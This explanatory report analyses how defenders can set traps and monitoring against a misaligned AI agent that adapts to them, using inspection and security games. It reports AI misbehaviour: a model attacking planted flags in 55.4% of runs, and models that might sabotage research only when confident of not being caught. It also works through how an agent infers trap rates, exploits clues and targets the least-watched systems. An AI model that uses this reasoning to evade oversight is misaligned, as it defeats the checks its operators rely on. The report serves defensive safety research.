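# Placing tripwires against a misaligned AI agent that adapts to them

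## Tripwires and the agent they are meant to catch

In AI safety, a tripwire is anything set to raise an alarm when an AI agent does something its operators have forbidden. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to do things like read files, run code and send requests. Operators cannot watch everything an agent does, and its goals may conflict with theirs. They can plant false opportunities to misbehave and see whether the agent takes them, and they can check a share of its real work. Computer security has long used both methods, but a capable AI agent may work out how the tripwires are set and behave well only where it expects one.

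A planted password is a simple tripwire. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, but a thief who copies the file can often unscramble many of them. *Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed storing several false passwords beside each user's real one, so that the thief can't tell which is real. A separate server records which one is real and raises an alarm when anyone tries to log in with a false one. With nineteen false passwords beside the real one, a thief who picks blindly triggers the alarm nineteen times in twenty. The technique has proved harder to put into practice, and *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (Das and Kundu, 2025) found that the major authentication platforms had still not adopted it after more than a decade of research.

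For AI, the counterpart is a staged chance to do harm. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute cast a model as a coding assistant inside an AI company. The assistant helped study or alter an AI model, sometimes itself, through tasks such as generating training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor for live traffic. A second model simulated the users and the tools' replies. Some of the research aimed to reduce a model's self-preservation or change its values, which might give the assistant a motive to sabotage the work, and every scenario gave it an opportunity. UK AISI's shorter account gives subtle bugs in oversight mechanisms as one form such sabotage could take. The testers found no sabotage in any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but the ones that people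 reviewed were all false alarms.

Nobody in those scenarios asked the assistant to sabotage anything, so a staged opportunity of this kind measures whether a model will sabotage code without being told to. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes a test that instead measures whether a model is able to. The testers instruct the model to hide a fault in evaluation software and then see whether a checking model finds it.

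### Traps and monitoring

The false passwords and staged research tasks are traps, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that are made to look real and do no harm if the agent takes them. Security writers call a trap a decoy or a honeypot, though "honeypot" often means a whole fake computer or service. A honeytoken is a trap that consists only of data. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating honeytokens, Lance Spitzner, an early writer on the subject, listed four kinds: fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and made-up credentials.

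Monitoring means checking what an agent does with real opportunities, usually only a share of them. Despite its name, the best-known program called Tripwire is a monitor and sets no traps. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) describes how it checks a computer's real files for unauthorised changes.

When a monitor catches an agent, the act was real and the damage may already be done. A trap avoids this risk because nothing of value is lost when an agent takes it, but it has to look real, and an agent that recognizes it can leave it alone. A monitored opportunity is real, so an agent can't distinguish it from an unmonitored one unless the monitoring itself is visible.

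Traps are also supposed to give cleaner evidence than monitors, because monitors have to separate misconduct from honest work that looks odd, while an honest user should have no reason to touch a fake asset. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) reports an exception in which the honest user was an AI agent. The agent already had the correct key to a service, but it found a planted key that looked like a leak, chose that one instead, and lost its access. This was a single exploratory run with a small model, so it can't tell us how often honest agents take the bait. But it does show that defenders have to check the assumption that only attackers will.

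### Where the idea comes from, and a second meaning of the word

A 1976 US federal glossary defined "entrapment" as planting apparent flaws in a system to detect or confuse intruders. Honeypots became a standard security tool over the following decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to advanced AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists tripwires among the ways to limit what an AI can do. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13*, the developers run tests that the system does not know about and shut it down if it crosses a set limit. They may also add "honey pots" to tempt a bad system into revealing itself. AI safety writers still tend to include the shutdown in the definition, as plex and Dakara do in *Tripwire*. This report uses the term more broadly and requires only that a tripwire raise an alarm, whatever response follows.

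Bostrom's tripwires could test a system's abilities as well as its behaviour, and in AI companies' safety policies the word refers to abilities. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses "tripwire" for the condition in a commitment of the form "if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place". One of his candidates for X is the ability to talk a non-expert through producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI's safety policy currently has a threshold of this type, the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human help. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach this level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

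A perfectly obedient model can cross a capability threshold just by becoming good enough at something, and crossing it places an obligation on the company. A tripwire, as the term is used here, goes off only when the agent does something forbidden.

### What the defender wants

A defender may set tripwires for screening, deterrence, or study. Screening means finding out whether an agent is misaligned from how it acts in tests. Deterrence means making a misaligned agent behave well because an alarm might go off. The third purpose is to learn how an attacker works. In 1991, for example, Bill Cheswick and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories kept an intruder inside a sealed-off part of a machine for several months to watch what he did.

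These aims conflict. A trap screens only if the agent takes it, so the defender wants the agent to think the opportunity is safe, but deterrence works only if the agent suspects that it isn't. Fred Cohen, who wrote an early honeypot program, argued that every machine running it should carry a mark by which attackers could detect it, because the mark might put them off. This makes sense for deterrence but would defeat the purpose of screening. A defender who deters every agent also catches none, and a misaligned agent that behaves because it expects an alarm looks the same from outside as an agent with no wish to misbehave.

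Studying the attacker conflicts with stopping it. Cheswick could watch the intruder for months only because he let him carry on. In another of Ghifiardi's runs, the system cut off each of three attacking agents the first time it used the planted key, 39 to 59 seconds after the agent received the key. Cutting an agent off this early limits the damage but also prevents further study of its behavior.

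These aims are all distinct from prevention. Ghifiardi ran 60 sessions in which a small model tried to export protected records from a mock service. With a real key exposed on a debugging page, the model succeeded in all 20 sessions. It succeeded in none of the 20 sessions with the page removed, and in none of the 20 with a planted key in place of the real one. Closing the leak therefore accounted for all the measurable prevention. The planted key also revealed who was attacking, because the model used it, and lost its access, in 19 of the 20 sessions.

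### The agent

Tripwires are hard to analyze only when the opponent is both misaligned and adaptive. A misaligned agent has goals that conflict with the defender's, and it acts on them when it expects to gain more than it would lose. An adaptive agent infers the defender's strategy and chooses its best reply. It might infer the strategy from published descriptions of safety tests, from experience, or by considering what it would do in the defender's place. Assuming such an agent means dropping Bostrom's condition that the system is tested without its knowledge.

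The agent may know the strategy for placing tripwires, such as that one opportunity in ten is a trap, without knowing which opportunities are traps. It also cannot switch the tripwires off. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), a paper on AI agents that leak credentials, similarly assumes that the attacker may know that honeytokens and monitors are in use but cannot alter the model, its standing instructions or the monitoring.

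This description of the agent is an assumption, made to work out how a defender should set tripwires against such an agent. Present systems may or may not fit it, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises, in which the goal is to capture a hidden string called a flag, and planted a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, where a well-behaved model should not go. At its highest reasoning setting, and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted flags in 55.4% of runs. An agent that suspected traps and wanted to avoid setting them off would be unlikely to do that. GPT-6 Astra never attacked them. OpenAI warns that this result does not show the model would respect every boundary elsewhere, since the test covers two planted services in one unusual kind of task.

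The zero result in the UK tests has a similar limit. Souly and colleagues point out that a model might sabotage research only where it is highly confident that nobody would catch it. Such a model would closely resemble the agent assumed here, and their tests could have missed it, particularly if it was good enough at telling a test from real use (evaluation awareness).

I don't think treating a calculating agent as the worst case guarantees that tripwires built for it will deter other kinds of agents.

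Tripwires can easily screen for an agent that never weighs the risk of being caught, but adding more of them won't deter it.

### The game

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides, can be used to model the calculating agent. Suppose the agent meets 100 real opportunities to misbehave, such as chances to slip a flaw into safety code. A payoff is a number for what an outcome is worth to a player. The agent's payoff is 10 for misusing one of these opportunities unnoticed and 0 for behaving. If the defender catches the misuse, the agent's payoff is −40, perhaps because the operators retrain it or take it out of service. The figures are illustrative, and the payoff units are arbitrary, since doubling every payoff would change no decision.

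Let p be the chance that the defender catches the agent. The expected payoff of misbehaving, its average over many tries, is then

10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p.

If the defender checks 10 of the 100 opportunities at random and a check never misses, p is 0.1 and misbehaving is worth 9 − 4 = 5 to the agent. Behaving is worth 0, so the agent's best reply is to misbehave. A best reply is the choice with the highest expected payoff given what the defender does. If the defender checks 50, misbehaving is worth 5 − 20 = −15 and the best reply is to behave. The calculation is the same if the risk comes from traps instead of checks. The break-even rate is the trap rate at which misbehaving and behaving are worth the same to the agent, and it lies somewhere between these two cases.

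Checking at random matters because if the defender always checked the same ten opportunities and the agent knew which, the agent would pick one of the other ninety and collect the full 10. Choosing by fixed probabilities instead of a predictable rule is called a mixed strategy. Even an agent that knows the exact probabilities can't tell whether the opportunity in front of it is safe.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. Suppose checks use up some of the defender's resources, but are worth doing when the agent is sure to misbehave. If the defender never checks, the agent misbehaves, and checking becomes worthwhile. If the defender always checks, the agent behaves, and checking becomes a waste. So no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, both sides randomize. The defender checks just often enough to leave the agent indifferent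 between behaving and misbehaving, and the agent misbehaves just often enough to justify the resources spent on checks.

The defender can do better if it can commit to a strategy, fixing it in advance and keeping to it after the agent has reacted. In *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017) explain that security models often cast the defender as a leader who moves first and the attacker as a follower who observes and reacts. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. To solve it, the defender works backwards, finding the attacker's best reply to each possible strategy and then choosing the strategy whose reply leaves the defender best off.

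The strategy is hard to keep to. If a defender's commitment to 50 checks makes the agent behave, the checks will find nothing, and the defender will be tempted to skip them to save money. An agent that foresees this has no reason to behave in the first place. The defender therefore needs something that enforces the commitment, such as an automatic draw that staff cannot quietly switch off.

The last tool is Bayes' rule, which a player can use to revise a probability given new evidence. If 10 traps are added to the 100 real opportunities, a given opportunity is a trap with probability 10/110, or about 9%. Now suppose some clue appears in 6 of the 10 traps and 6 of the 100 real opportunities. Seeing the clue raises the probability of a trap to 50%, because 6 of the 12 opportunities that show it are traps, and the agent's best reply is to leave those 12 alone. Only 4 of the 98 opportunities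 without the clue are traps. Misbehaving on one of these 98 is worth about 8 to the agent, compared with about 5.5 for misbehaving on an opportunity if it could not use the clue.

The defender can apply the same rule to the agent. Suppose the defender initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, that a misaligned model would take a particular trap half the time, and that an aligned one never would. If the model leaves the trap alone, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 5%. If a misaligned model would always recognise the trap and avoid it, the chance stays at 10%.

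## Setting the number of traps when the agent knows how common they are

The break-even rate depends on two numbers: g, the agent's gain from misusing a real opportunity unnoticed, and L, its loss if the defender catches it. Suppose for now that the defender monitors nothing, that the agent cannot tell traps from real opportunities, and that every real opportunity is worth the same. If a share r of the apparent opportunities are traps, the expected payoff of misbehaving on one of them is

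g × (1 − r) − L × r.

Behaving is worth 0, so the agent breaks even when

r = g / (g + L).

In the running example, g is 10 and L is 40, so the break-even rate is 10/50, or 20%. To reach that rate, the defender needs g/L traps for each real opportunity, which is a quarter of a trap here. A defender with 100 real opportunities therefore needs 25 traps, which make up 20% of the 125 total opportunities. This assumes that the agent's belief about the rate is correct, because the agent acts on the rate it believes.

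### Deterring the agent or catching it

With 10 traps, as in the earlier example, misbehaving has a positive expected value for the agent, so it takes every opportunity. On average, one attempt in eleven sets off an alarm and the other ten do real harm. With 30 traps, the trap rate is about 23%, the expected value of an attempt is about −1.5, and the agent never misbehaves. It does no harm, but it looks just like an aligned agent, so the defender learns nothing about it.

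As the defender adds traps, the chance of catching a misaligned agent on a single attempt therefore rises to almost 20% and then drops abruptly to zero. An attempt is worth 0.3 to the agent with 24 traps and −0.3 with 26, so adding those two traps turns an agent that always misbehaves into one that never does. A defender can deter the agent by keeping the trap rate above break-even, but catching it requires staying below that rate and accepting the harm the agent does in the meantime.

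The drop is less abrupt when the defender is unsure of the agent's gain. Suppose g might be 5 or 20, with L still at 40. The first kind of agent breaks even at 12.5 traps and the second at 50. If the defender sets 25, the traps deter the first kind but not the second, which misbehaves and hits a trap one time in five.

At exactly 25 traps the agent is indifferent between behaving and misbehaving, so the outcome depends on how it breaks the tie. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives the usual argument for assuming that it behaves. If it misbehaved, the defender could raise the rate slightly and make behaving strictly better, so misbehaving at the tie cannot be part of an equilibrium in which the defender commits first.

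*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that agents break ties in whatever way is worst for the auditor. In its example, half the applicants for a benefit are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and those entitled to 1 may claim 2. A false claim costs the applicant 4 if the auditor checks it, so lying pays unless the auditor checks at least a quarter of the high claims. If the auditor checks slightly more than a quarter, everyone tells the truth, and its payoff can get as close to 15/8 as it likes without reaching it. If it checks exactly a quarter, everyone entitled to 1 may lie, and its payoff falls to 1/4. For someone setting traps, both assumptions lead to the same advice, which is to set 26 traps rather than 25.

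In practice the margin should be much wider than one trap, because nobody knows g and L that precisely. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) sets the exact tie aside for this reason. The book deals largely with nuclear safeguards, where an inspector can seldom quantify what a state would gain by cheating. In one case, the inspector can visit once during the year, on one of three possible dates, and a final check at the end of the year uncovers any violation. The longer a violation goes undetected, the more the operator gains. If the operator is certain to cheat, the inspector's best plan is to choose the three dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The same plan deters the operator if its loss on detection is more than 11/6 of its gain per quarter. The inspector can therefore choose the plan without knowing the operator's payoffs, although those payoffs still determine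 whether one visit is enough.

Similarly, if all opportunities are worth the same, the defender can place a given number of traps at random without knowing g or L, but must estimate both to decide how many to use.

### Agents with more to gain

If the agent's gain is 1,000 instead of 10, the break-even rate rises to 1,000/1,040, or about 96%, and the defender needs 2,500 traps beside the 100 real opportunities, or 25 for each one. A small loss has the same effect as a large gain. The defender needs 1,000 traps to deter an agent that gains 10 but loses only 1 when caught. A model that expects its operators to retire it soon whatever it does might be in that position. Traps alone can't realistically deter an agent whose gain is much larger than its loss.

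Monitoring reduces the number of traps needed. Suppose the defender checks a share m of the real opportunities, and a check detects misuse with probability λ. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) uses the same λ in an inspection game and interprets it as the efficiency of inspection. An attempt now fails if the agent hits a trap, or if it hits a real opportunity that the defender checks successfully. The chance of that is

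r + (1 − r) × m × λ.

The agent breaks even when this equals g/(g + L). Solving for the number of traps per real opportunity gives

(g − m × λ × (g + L)) / L.

If the defender checks 10 of the 100 real opportunities and misses nothing, the running example needs 13 traps instead of 25. If the checks miss half of what they should find, it needs 19. The formula applies only if a successful check stops the agent before it gains anything. If the alarm comes too late and the agent keeps its 10 before losing 40, the defender needs 15 traps even with perfect checks.

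The table shows the break-even number of traps for 100 real opportunities and a loss of 40, rounded up, when checks never miss.

| Agent's gain | No monitoring | 10 checked | 50 checked | 90 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 250 | 215 | 75 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,240 | 1,200 | 160 |

Each additional check replaces (g + L)/L traps, which is 1.25 traps when the gain is 10 and 26 when it is 1,000. When the agent has a lot to gain, the defender should therefore put effort into monitoring first, unless traps take very few resources. But at a gain of 1,000, a monitor that detects less than 96% of the misuse it checks cannot deter the agent alone, even if it checks everything, so traps are needed as well.

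### Repeated attempts

A low trap rate looks more effective when the agent makes many attempts. If 5% of opportunities are traps and the agent makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that it hits at least one trap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is useful for screening, but even if the first alarm stops the agent, it will on average have misused about 12 real opportunities by then, or by the end of its 20 attempts if it triggers no alarm.

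The 64% chance of hitting a trap at some point does not deter the agent. At a trap rate of 5%, each attempt has an expected value of 7.5 to the agent, and the whole series is worth about 96, even allowing for the likely loss. The agent has no reason to stop early, because it keeps whatever it gained before the alarm.

Sparse traps deter an agent best when its plan requires many suspicious steps and it gains nothing until the last one. Von Stengel's model lets the reward vary between violations, and his example is a thief of nuclear material who gains most once he has enough for a bomb. Suppose an agent needs 20 undetected steps and gains only at the end. With 5% traps, it succeeds 36% of the time, so the plan is worth starting only if the final gain is above about 72. At the same trap rate, a single act is worthwhile if the gain is above about 2.

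Repetition can also help the agent if it can count the inspections. The study of inspection games began with arms control, and *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) analyzes how an inspector should spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events. In Dresher's game, as von Stengel describes it, the inspected party sees each inspection and knows how many are left. With two periods, one inspection, and the running example's gain of 10 and loss of 40, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/6 and otherwise save the inspection for the second. It can't always save the inspection, because then the agent could safely misbehave in the first period. If the inspector commits to this plan, the agent behaves in the first period, but one time in six it sees the inspection used up and safely misbehaves in the second.

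The defender can avoid this problem by deciding independently in each period whether to inspect. If it inspects with a probability just above 20% each time, the agent never has a safe period. The defender then uses about 0.4 inspections on average, but about one time in 25 it has to inspect twice. Von Stengel suggests something similar for treaties, which could set an overall frequency of inspection instead of a fixed number and use a public randomising device.

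### When the defender cannot commit

So far the defender has fixed a rate and kept to it. In the classical inspection game it can't, and both sides choose at the same time. Suppose a check costs the defender c, and catching a violation is worth b to it, with b larger than c. (For traps, c would be the cost of setting one.) If the agent misbehaves with probability x, a check is worth

b × x − c

to the defender. As the previous section explained, in equilibrium each side has to be indifferent. The defender is indifferent when x = c/b, and the agent is indifferent when the chance of a check is g/(g + L). With c = 1 and b = 10, the agent misbehaves 10% of the time and the defender checks 20% of the time.

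The agent's rate of misbehaviour, c/b, does not depend on its gain or its penalty. If the defender raises the penalty L from 40 to 90, the checking rate falls from 20% to 10% and the agent still misbehaves 10% of the time. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) call this the central paradox of law enforcement in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. A harsher penalty makes the agent misbehave less at first. Checks then find too little to be worthwhile, so the defender cuts them, and the agent misbehaves more until checking is worthwhile again. The political scientist George Tsebelis used the game to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating an opponent as a fixed part of the environment. An example is asking "what is the probability of being caught?" as if the police would not respond to how people drive.

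Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls the general pattern, in which each side's incentives change only what the other side does, the strategic incentive effect. A defender that can't commit to a checking rate in advance and wants less misconduct should therefore change its own incentives. For example, halving the cost of a check halves the rate of misconduct, from 10% to 5%.

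The paradox disappears if the defender can commit to a rate of checks. Von Stengel shows that in a single round of the game, an inspector who can commit to a strategy inspects at the same rate as one who can't, but the other side never violates. (In Dresher's game, where the number of inspections is fixed, the other side complies only until they run out.) In the example, the defender still checks 20% of the time, and misconduct falls from 10% to zero. The chapter *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats this kind of commitment as a natural part of the subject, since an inspector can announce its strategy and a violator can't. Harsher penalties also become useful again. Das and colleagues prove that raising the penalty can never hurt a committed auditor. If the penalty doubles, the auditor can halve its rate of audits, and so their cost, without changing anyone's incentives.

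### Testing the paradox on people

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the paradox in a laboratory in Leipzig with 196 subjects. Each subject first earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds as either an inspectee or an inspector. In each round, the computer grouped two inspectees with two inspectors. Each inspectee could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector watched one inspectee and could spend 5 points to check, which earned 10 points if that inspectee had stolen. An inspectee caught stealing was fined 6 points in the mild condition and 25 in the harsh one. One experiment ran 15 mild rounds followed by 15 harsh ones, and the other reversed the order.

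In equilibrium, theft should have stayed at 50% under both penalties, while inspection should have fallen from 83% under the mild penalty to 20% under the harsh one. (These payoffs count the thief's gain separately from the penalty, so the predicted inspection rates are 5/6 and 5/25.) The harsher penalty reduced inspection by less than predicted, and it also reduced theft. Both effects were statistically significant, and the effect on theft was stronger. There was more inspection and less theft than predicted under the harsh penalty, and less inspection and more theft than predicted under the mild one.

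Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works on people because people don't reason strategically well enough to cancel its effect. They compared their subjects with simulated players who misjudged what others were doing or made random errors in their own choices, and the subjects seemed to do both. The better a defender and an AI agent are at strategic reasoning, the closer they should come to the equilibrium in which harsher penalties achieve nothing, so a defender that plans to rely on penalties should make sure it can commit.

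A newer experiment separates the penalty, which offenders can see, from the chance of detection, which they can't. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three to play a single round. One member could take 1,500 points meant for a charity. Another chose the chance of detection, from 25% to 85%, and a higher chance cost more. The penalty ranged from 100 to 1,900 points. Depending on the group, the third member set it, the member who chose the chance of detection set it, or a computer drew it at random.

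When a person had chosen the penalty, enforcers combined higher penalties with more detection, the opposite of what the paradox predicts. But potential offenders' average estimate of the chance of detection hardly changed with the penalty. They guessed the actual level, out of five, only 28% to 42% of the time, depending on the type of group. They still took the money less often when the penalty was higher.

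People in this experiment responded to the visible penalty but were poor at inferring the hidden detection rate. An adaptive agent, by definition, infers that rate. If a real AI agent is more like these subjects, a defender could set enough traps to deter it in theory and still fail because it underestimates how common they are. This is one reason to consider announcing the rate.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

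The equilibrium also assumes that both sides calculate their best strategy. Ishikawa and Fontanari modelled players who instead copy whoever is doing better. In very large populations, the levels of crime and inspection then cycle around the equilibrium without settling there. In small populations, chance eventually leads to everyone offending or nobody offending, and the penalty affects which. Universal crime is most likely at intermediate penalties, and less likely when penalties are high or barely larger than the gain from crime. When inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, the outcome depends on the starting level of crime and not on the penalty. If crime starts below c/b, inspectors have no reason to inspect, and everyone ends up a criminal.

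AI models in training also adjust gradually, and researchers at Princeton have built an inspection game into the training itself. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, describe a solver, which answers a question, and an auditor, which decides whether to audit the answer. The solver gets some extra benefit Ω from misaligned behaviour, such as giving a persuasive wrong answer. It receives a reward r_A if it passes an audit or escapes one, and r_M if it fails. The auditor receives r_catch for catching a bad answer, pays r_audit for each audit, and pays a further r_fp for auditing a good answer. In equilibrium,

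chance of an audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

chance of an aligned answer = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp).

The first formula is the same break-even rate, with r_A − r_M in place of g + L because the solver keeps Ω even when caught. The second extends the c/b result to include false alarms. If the auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 1 per audit and has no penalty for false alarms, the solver misbehaves 10% of the time, as before. A false-alarm penalty of 1 raises that to 2/11, or 18%, because misconduct must now be more common for auditing to be worth the risk.

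The designers want the solver to always be aligned and the auditor to audit rarely, since audits use a lot of resources. No fixed set of rewards makes that an equilibrium as long as the solver can gain from misbehaving. Once the solver is reliable, the auditor learns to stop auditing, and then the solver learns to misbehave. The mixed equilibrium isn't stable under training either. But each update changes the models only a little, so Agarwal and colleagues vary the rewards over time to hold the pair near the desired state. A controller picks one of eight reward schemes, trains the solver and then the auditor under it, measures the results on separate problems, and uses those results when picking the next scheme.

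An experiment tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined to, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug in the program. Over 80 rounds of training with varying rewards, the share of all samples in which the solver submitted wrong code fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. The share ended at 59.8% and 60.8% with two fixed reward schemes, and at 62.2% when only the solver was trained. On 400 problems from a different benchmark, the solver trained with varying rewards submitted wrong code 57% of the time, compared with 84% for one of the fixed schemes.

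Part of that second improvement came from the solver declining more often, and it solved fewer of the 400 problems correctly than the solver trained with the fixed scheme. Each figure also comes from a single training run. More importantly for tripwires, the solver's errors were mostly the ordinary mistakes of a weak programmer. The experiment did not require it to work out how often the auditor would look and plan around that, as an adaptive agent would.

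Varying the rewards solves a problem that arises because the auditor also learns and has its own incentives. A defender who uses an automatic random draw to choose what to check avoids this problem, because the draw continues at the same rate however long the agent has behaved well.

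## Dividing traps and monitoring among targets

So far every real opportunity has been worth the same to the agent, but in practice some are worth far more. An agent that wants to influence its successors would gain a lot from a flaw in the code that trains them, and very little from a flaw in an internal web page. A defender with limited monitoring and a limited number of traps has to decide where to put them, and an adaptive agent will choose the best opening the defender leaves.

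### The security game

Game theorists model this problem as a security game. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) describe it in a compact form in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*. An attacker chooses one target from a list. The defender has fewer units of protection, such as guards or reviewers, than there are targets, and assigns them at random. A target's coverage probability is the chance that it has protection at a given moment, and these probabilities can't add up to more than the number of units. The attacker knows the probabilities but not where the units are when it attacks.

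Each target has four payoffs, which are what the attacker and the defender each get from an attack when the target is covered and when it is uncovered. One target in the paper gives the attacker 30 if uncovered and −10 if covered, and gives the defender −20 if uncovered and 5 if covered. The result depends only on which target is attacked and whether it is covered, so it doesn't matter which other targets are covered.

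Let U be the attacker's gain from an uncovered target, L its loss if the target turns out to be covered, and c the coverage probability. The expected payoff of an attack is U × (1 − c) − L × c, as in the previous section but with c in place of the trap rate. To hold it down to some level x, the defender needs a coverage of

c = (U − x) / (U + L).

Suppose an agent works on a company's training code, its access controls and its customer records. The agent gains 10, 6 and 2 from misusing them, and loses 5 if it is caught misusing any of them. The defender has one reviewer, who can check one of the three systems each day, so the defender has one unit of coverage to divide among them.

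Kiekintveld and colleagues' algorithm, ORIGAMI, starts with the most attractive target and adds coverage until the attacker would do equally well at the next one. It then adds coverage to both, keeping them equally attractive, until they match the third, and so on. It stops when the coverage runs out or when some target reaches 100% coverage, because the attacker's payoff at that target can't fall any further.

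In the example, covering the training code 27% of the time lowers its expected value to the agent from 10 to 6, the same as the access controls. Raising coverage to 53% for the training code and 36% for the access controls lowers both to 2, the same as the customer records. The defender divides the remaining 10% or so of the reviewer's time in proportion to 1/(U + L), which is 1/15, 1/11 and 1/7, so that all three values fall by the same amount. The final split is about 56%, 39% and 5%, and the agent can expect 1.66 whichever target it attacks.

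The table compares this with two simpler ways of dividing the reviewer's time.

| Split | Training code | Access controls | Customer records | Agent's best expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.00 |
| In proportion to value | 56% | 33% | 11% | 2.33 |
| ORIGAMI | 56% | 39% | 5% | 1.66 |

The equal split leaves the training code too exposed. The proportional split gets the training code almost right, but it puts 11% on the customer records, which the agent would have ignored anyway, and leaves the access controls as the agent's best target. Extra coverage is wasted on a target if the agent already prefers another one.

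Even the best split does not deter this agent, because its expected payoff from misbehaving is still 1.66. The standard security game assumes that the attacker will attack something. If the agent can instead behave for a payoff of 0, the defender has to cover each target at its break-even rate to deter it, which is 67% for the training code, 55% for the access controls and 29% for the customer records. This takes about 1.5 reviewers. The defender could also raise the penalty. In audit games, a variant of security games that Jeremiah Blocki and colleagues introduced, the defender chooses both the coverage and the size of the penalty, and a harsher penalty has a downside for the defender. In the example, one reviewer is enough if the agent's penalty for being caught is 11 instead of 5.

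ORIGAMI doesn't use the defender's payoffs. It gives the best coverage as long as, whichever target is attacked, the defender would prefer it covered and the attacker would prefer it uncovered. If the defender gave extra coverage to the system it most feared losing, it would have to take that coverage from another system, and the agent would attack that one instead. The defender's payoffs matter only for breaking the tie among targets the agent finds equally attractive. Suppose a leak of customer records would be the worst outcome for the defender, and tampering with access controls would be the easiest to repair. The defender can break the tie by moving one percentage point of coverage from the access controls to the customer records. Attacking the access controls is then worth 1.77 to the agent and attacking the records 1.59, so the agent strictly prefers the access controls.

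### Large games and field use

The number of ways to assign protection grows very quickly. Ten units can cover 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways. ORIGAMI avoids listing them by working only with the 100 coverage probabilities, one for each target. In a single trial on 2009 hardware, it solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 units in about an hour and a half.

This speed depends on every unit being free to cover any target. Air marshals lack that freedom because a marshal who flies out has to fly back, so each one covers flights in pairs. Suppose one marshal can cover either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3. No schedule can then give flights 1 and 3 50% coverage each and flight 2 none, even though that coverage adds up to one marshal. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (2017) reports that the best exact method for scheduling air marshals handled up to 200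 flights, while about 3,500 international flights left the United States each day. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) handles the same problem by adding constraints that rule out coverage probabilities no real assignment could produce. The problem would also arise in AI oversight if, for example, the people who can review training code can't judge biology experiments. Automated monitors that can check any kind of work would bring the defender closer to the case where every unit can cover any target.

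Security agencies have used these games for years to schedule patrols. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo et al., 2026) lists examples from Los Angeles International Airport, the Federal Air Marshal Service and the US Coast Guard, and puts the savings to the US government at over $100 million. The savings are evidence that the schedules are practical and use resources well, but they don't show how many attackers the schedules deterred, which is hard to measure when attacks are rare.

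### When the defender does not know what the agent wants

The example assumed that the agent cares most about training code. An agent that wanted money might instead value customer records at 10 and training code at 2. A Bayesian security game handles this uncertainty by giving a probability to each of several attacker types, each with its own payoffs. The defender still commits to a single set of coverage probabilities, and each type chooses its best reply.

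Suppose the defender loses whatever the agent gains. The split of 56%, 39% and 5% limits an agent that wants influence to an expected gain of 1.66, but an agent that wants money can expect to gain 9.3 because the customer records are almost unprotected. A compromise split of 40.5%, 19% and 40.5% limits either agent to an expected gain of 3.9.

The split with the lower average loss depends on how likely the agent is to want influence. If the chance is 80%, preparing only for that agent gives an average loss of 3.2, compared with 3.9 for the compromise. The compromise has the lower average loss once the chance falls below about 70%. A defender more concerned about the worst case than the average should choose the compromise in either case.

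### Disguising traps as targets

Besides monitoring real targets, a defender can add false ones and choose how valuable they look. In earlier honeypot games all machines looked alike, and the defender could do no better than place honeypots at random. Pibil, Lisy and colleagues (2012) gave machines different values in the honeypot selection game, described in *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Allocation in Computer Networks*. The defender knows the real machines' values and adds a fixed number of honeypots, choosing an apparent value for each. The attacker sees the whole list of values, knows how many machines are honeypots, and picks one machine to attack. It gains the machine's value if the machine is real and nothing if it is a honeypot.

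Making every trap look as tempting as possible can fail against a sophisticated attacker. Pibil and colleagues give the example of a network with real servers worth 4 and 3 and a honeypot disguised as a server worth 5. A naive attacker goes for the honeypot, but a sophisticated one may decide that it is "too good to be true" and attack the server worth 4.

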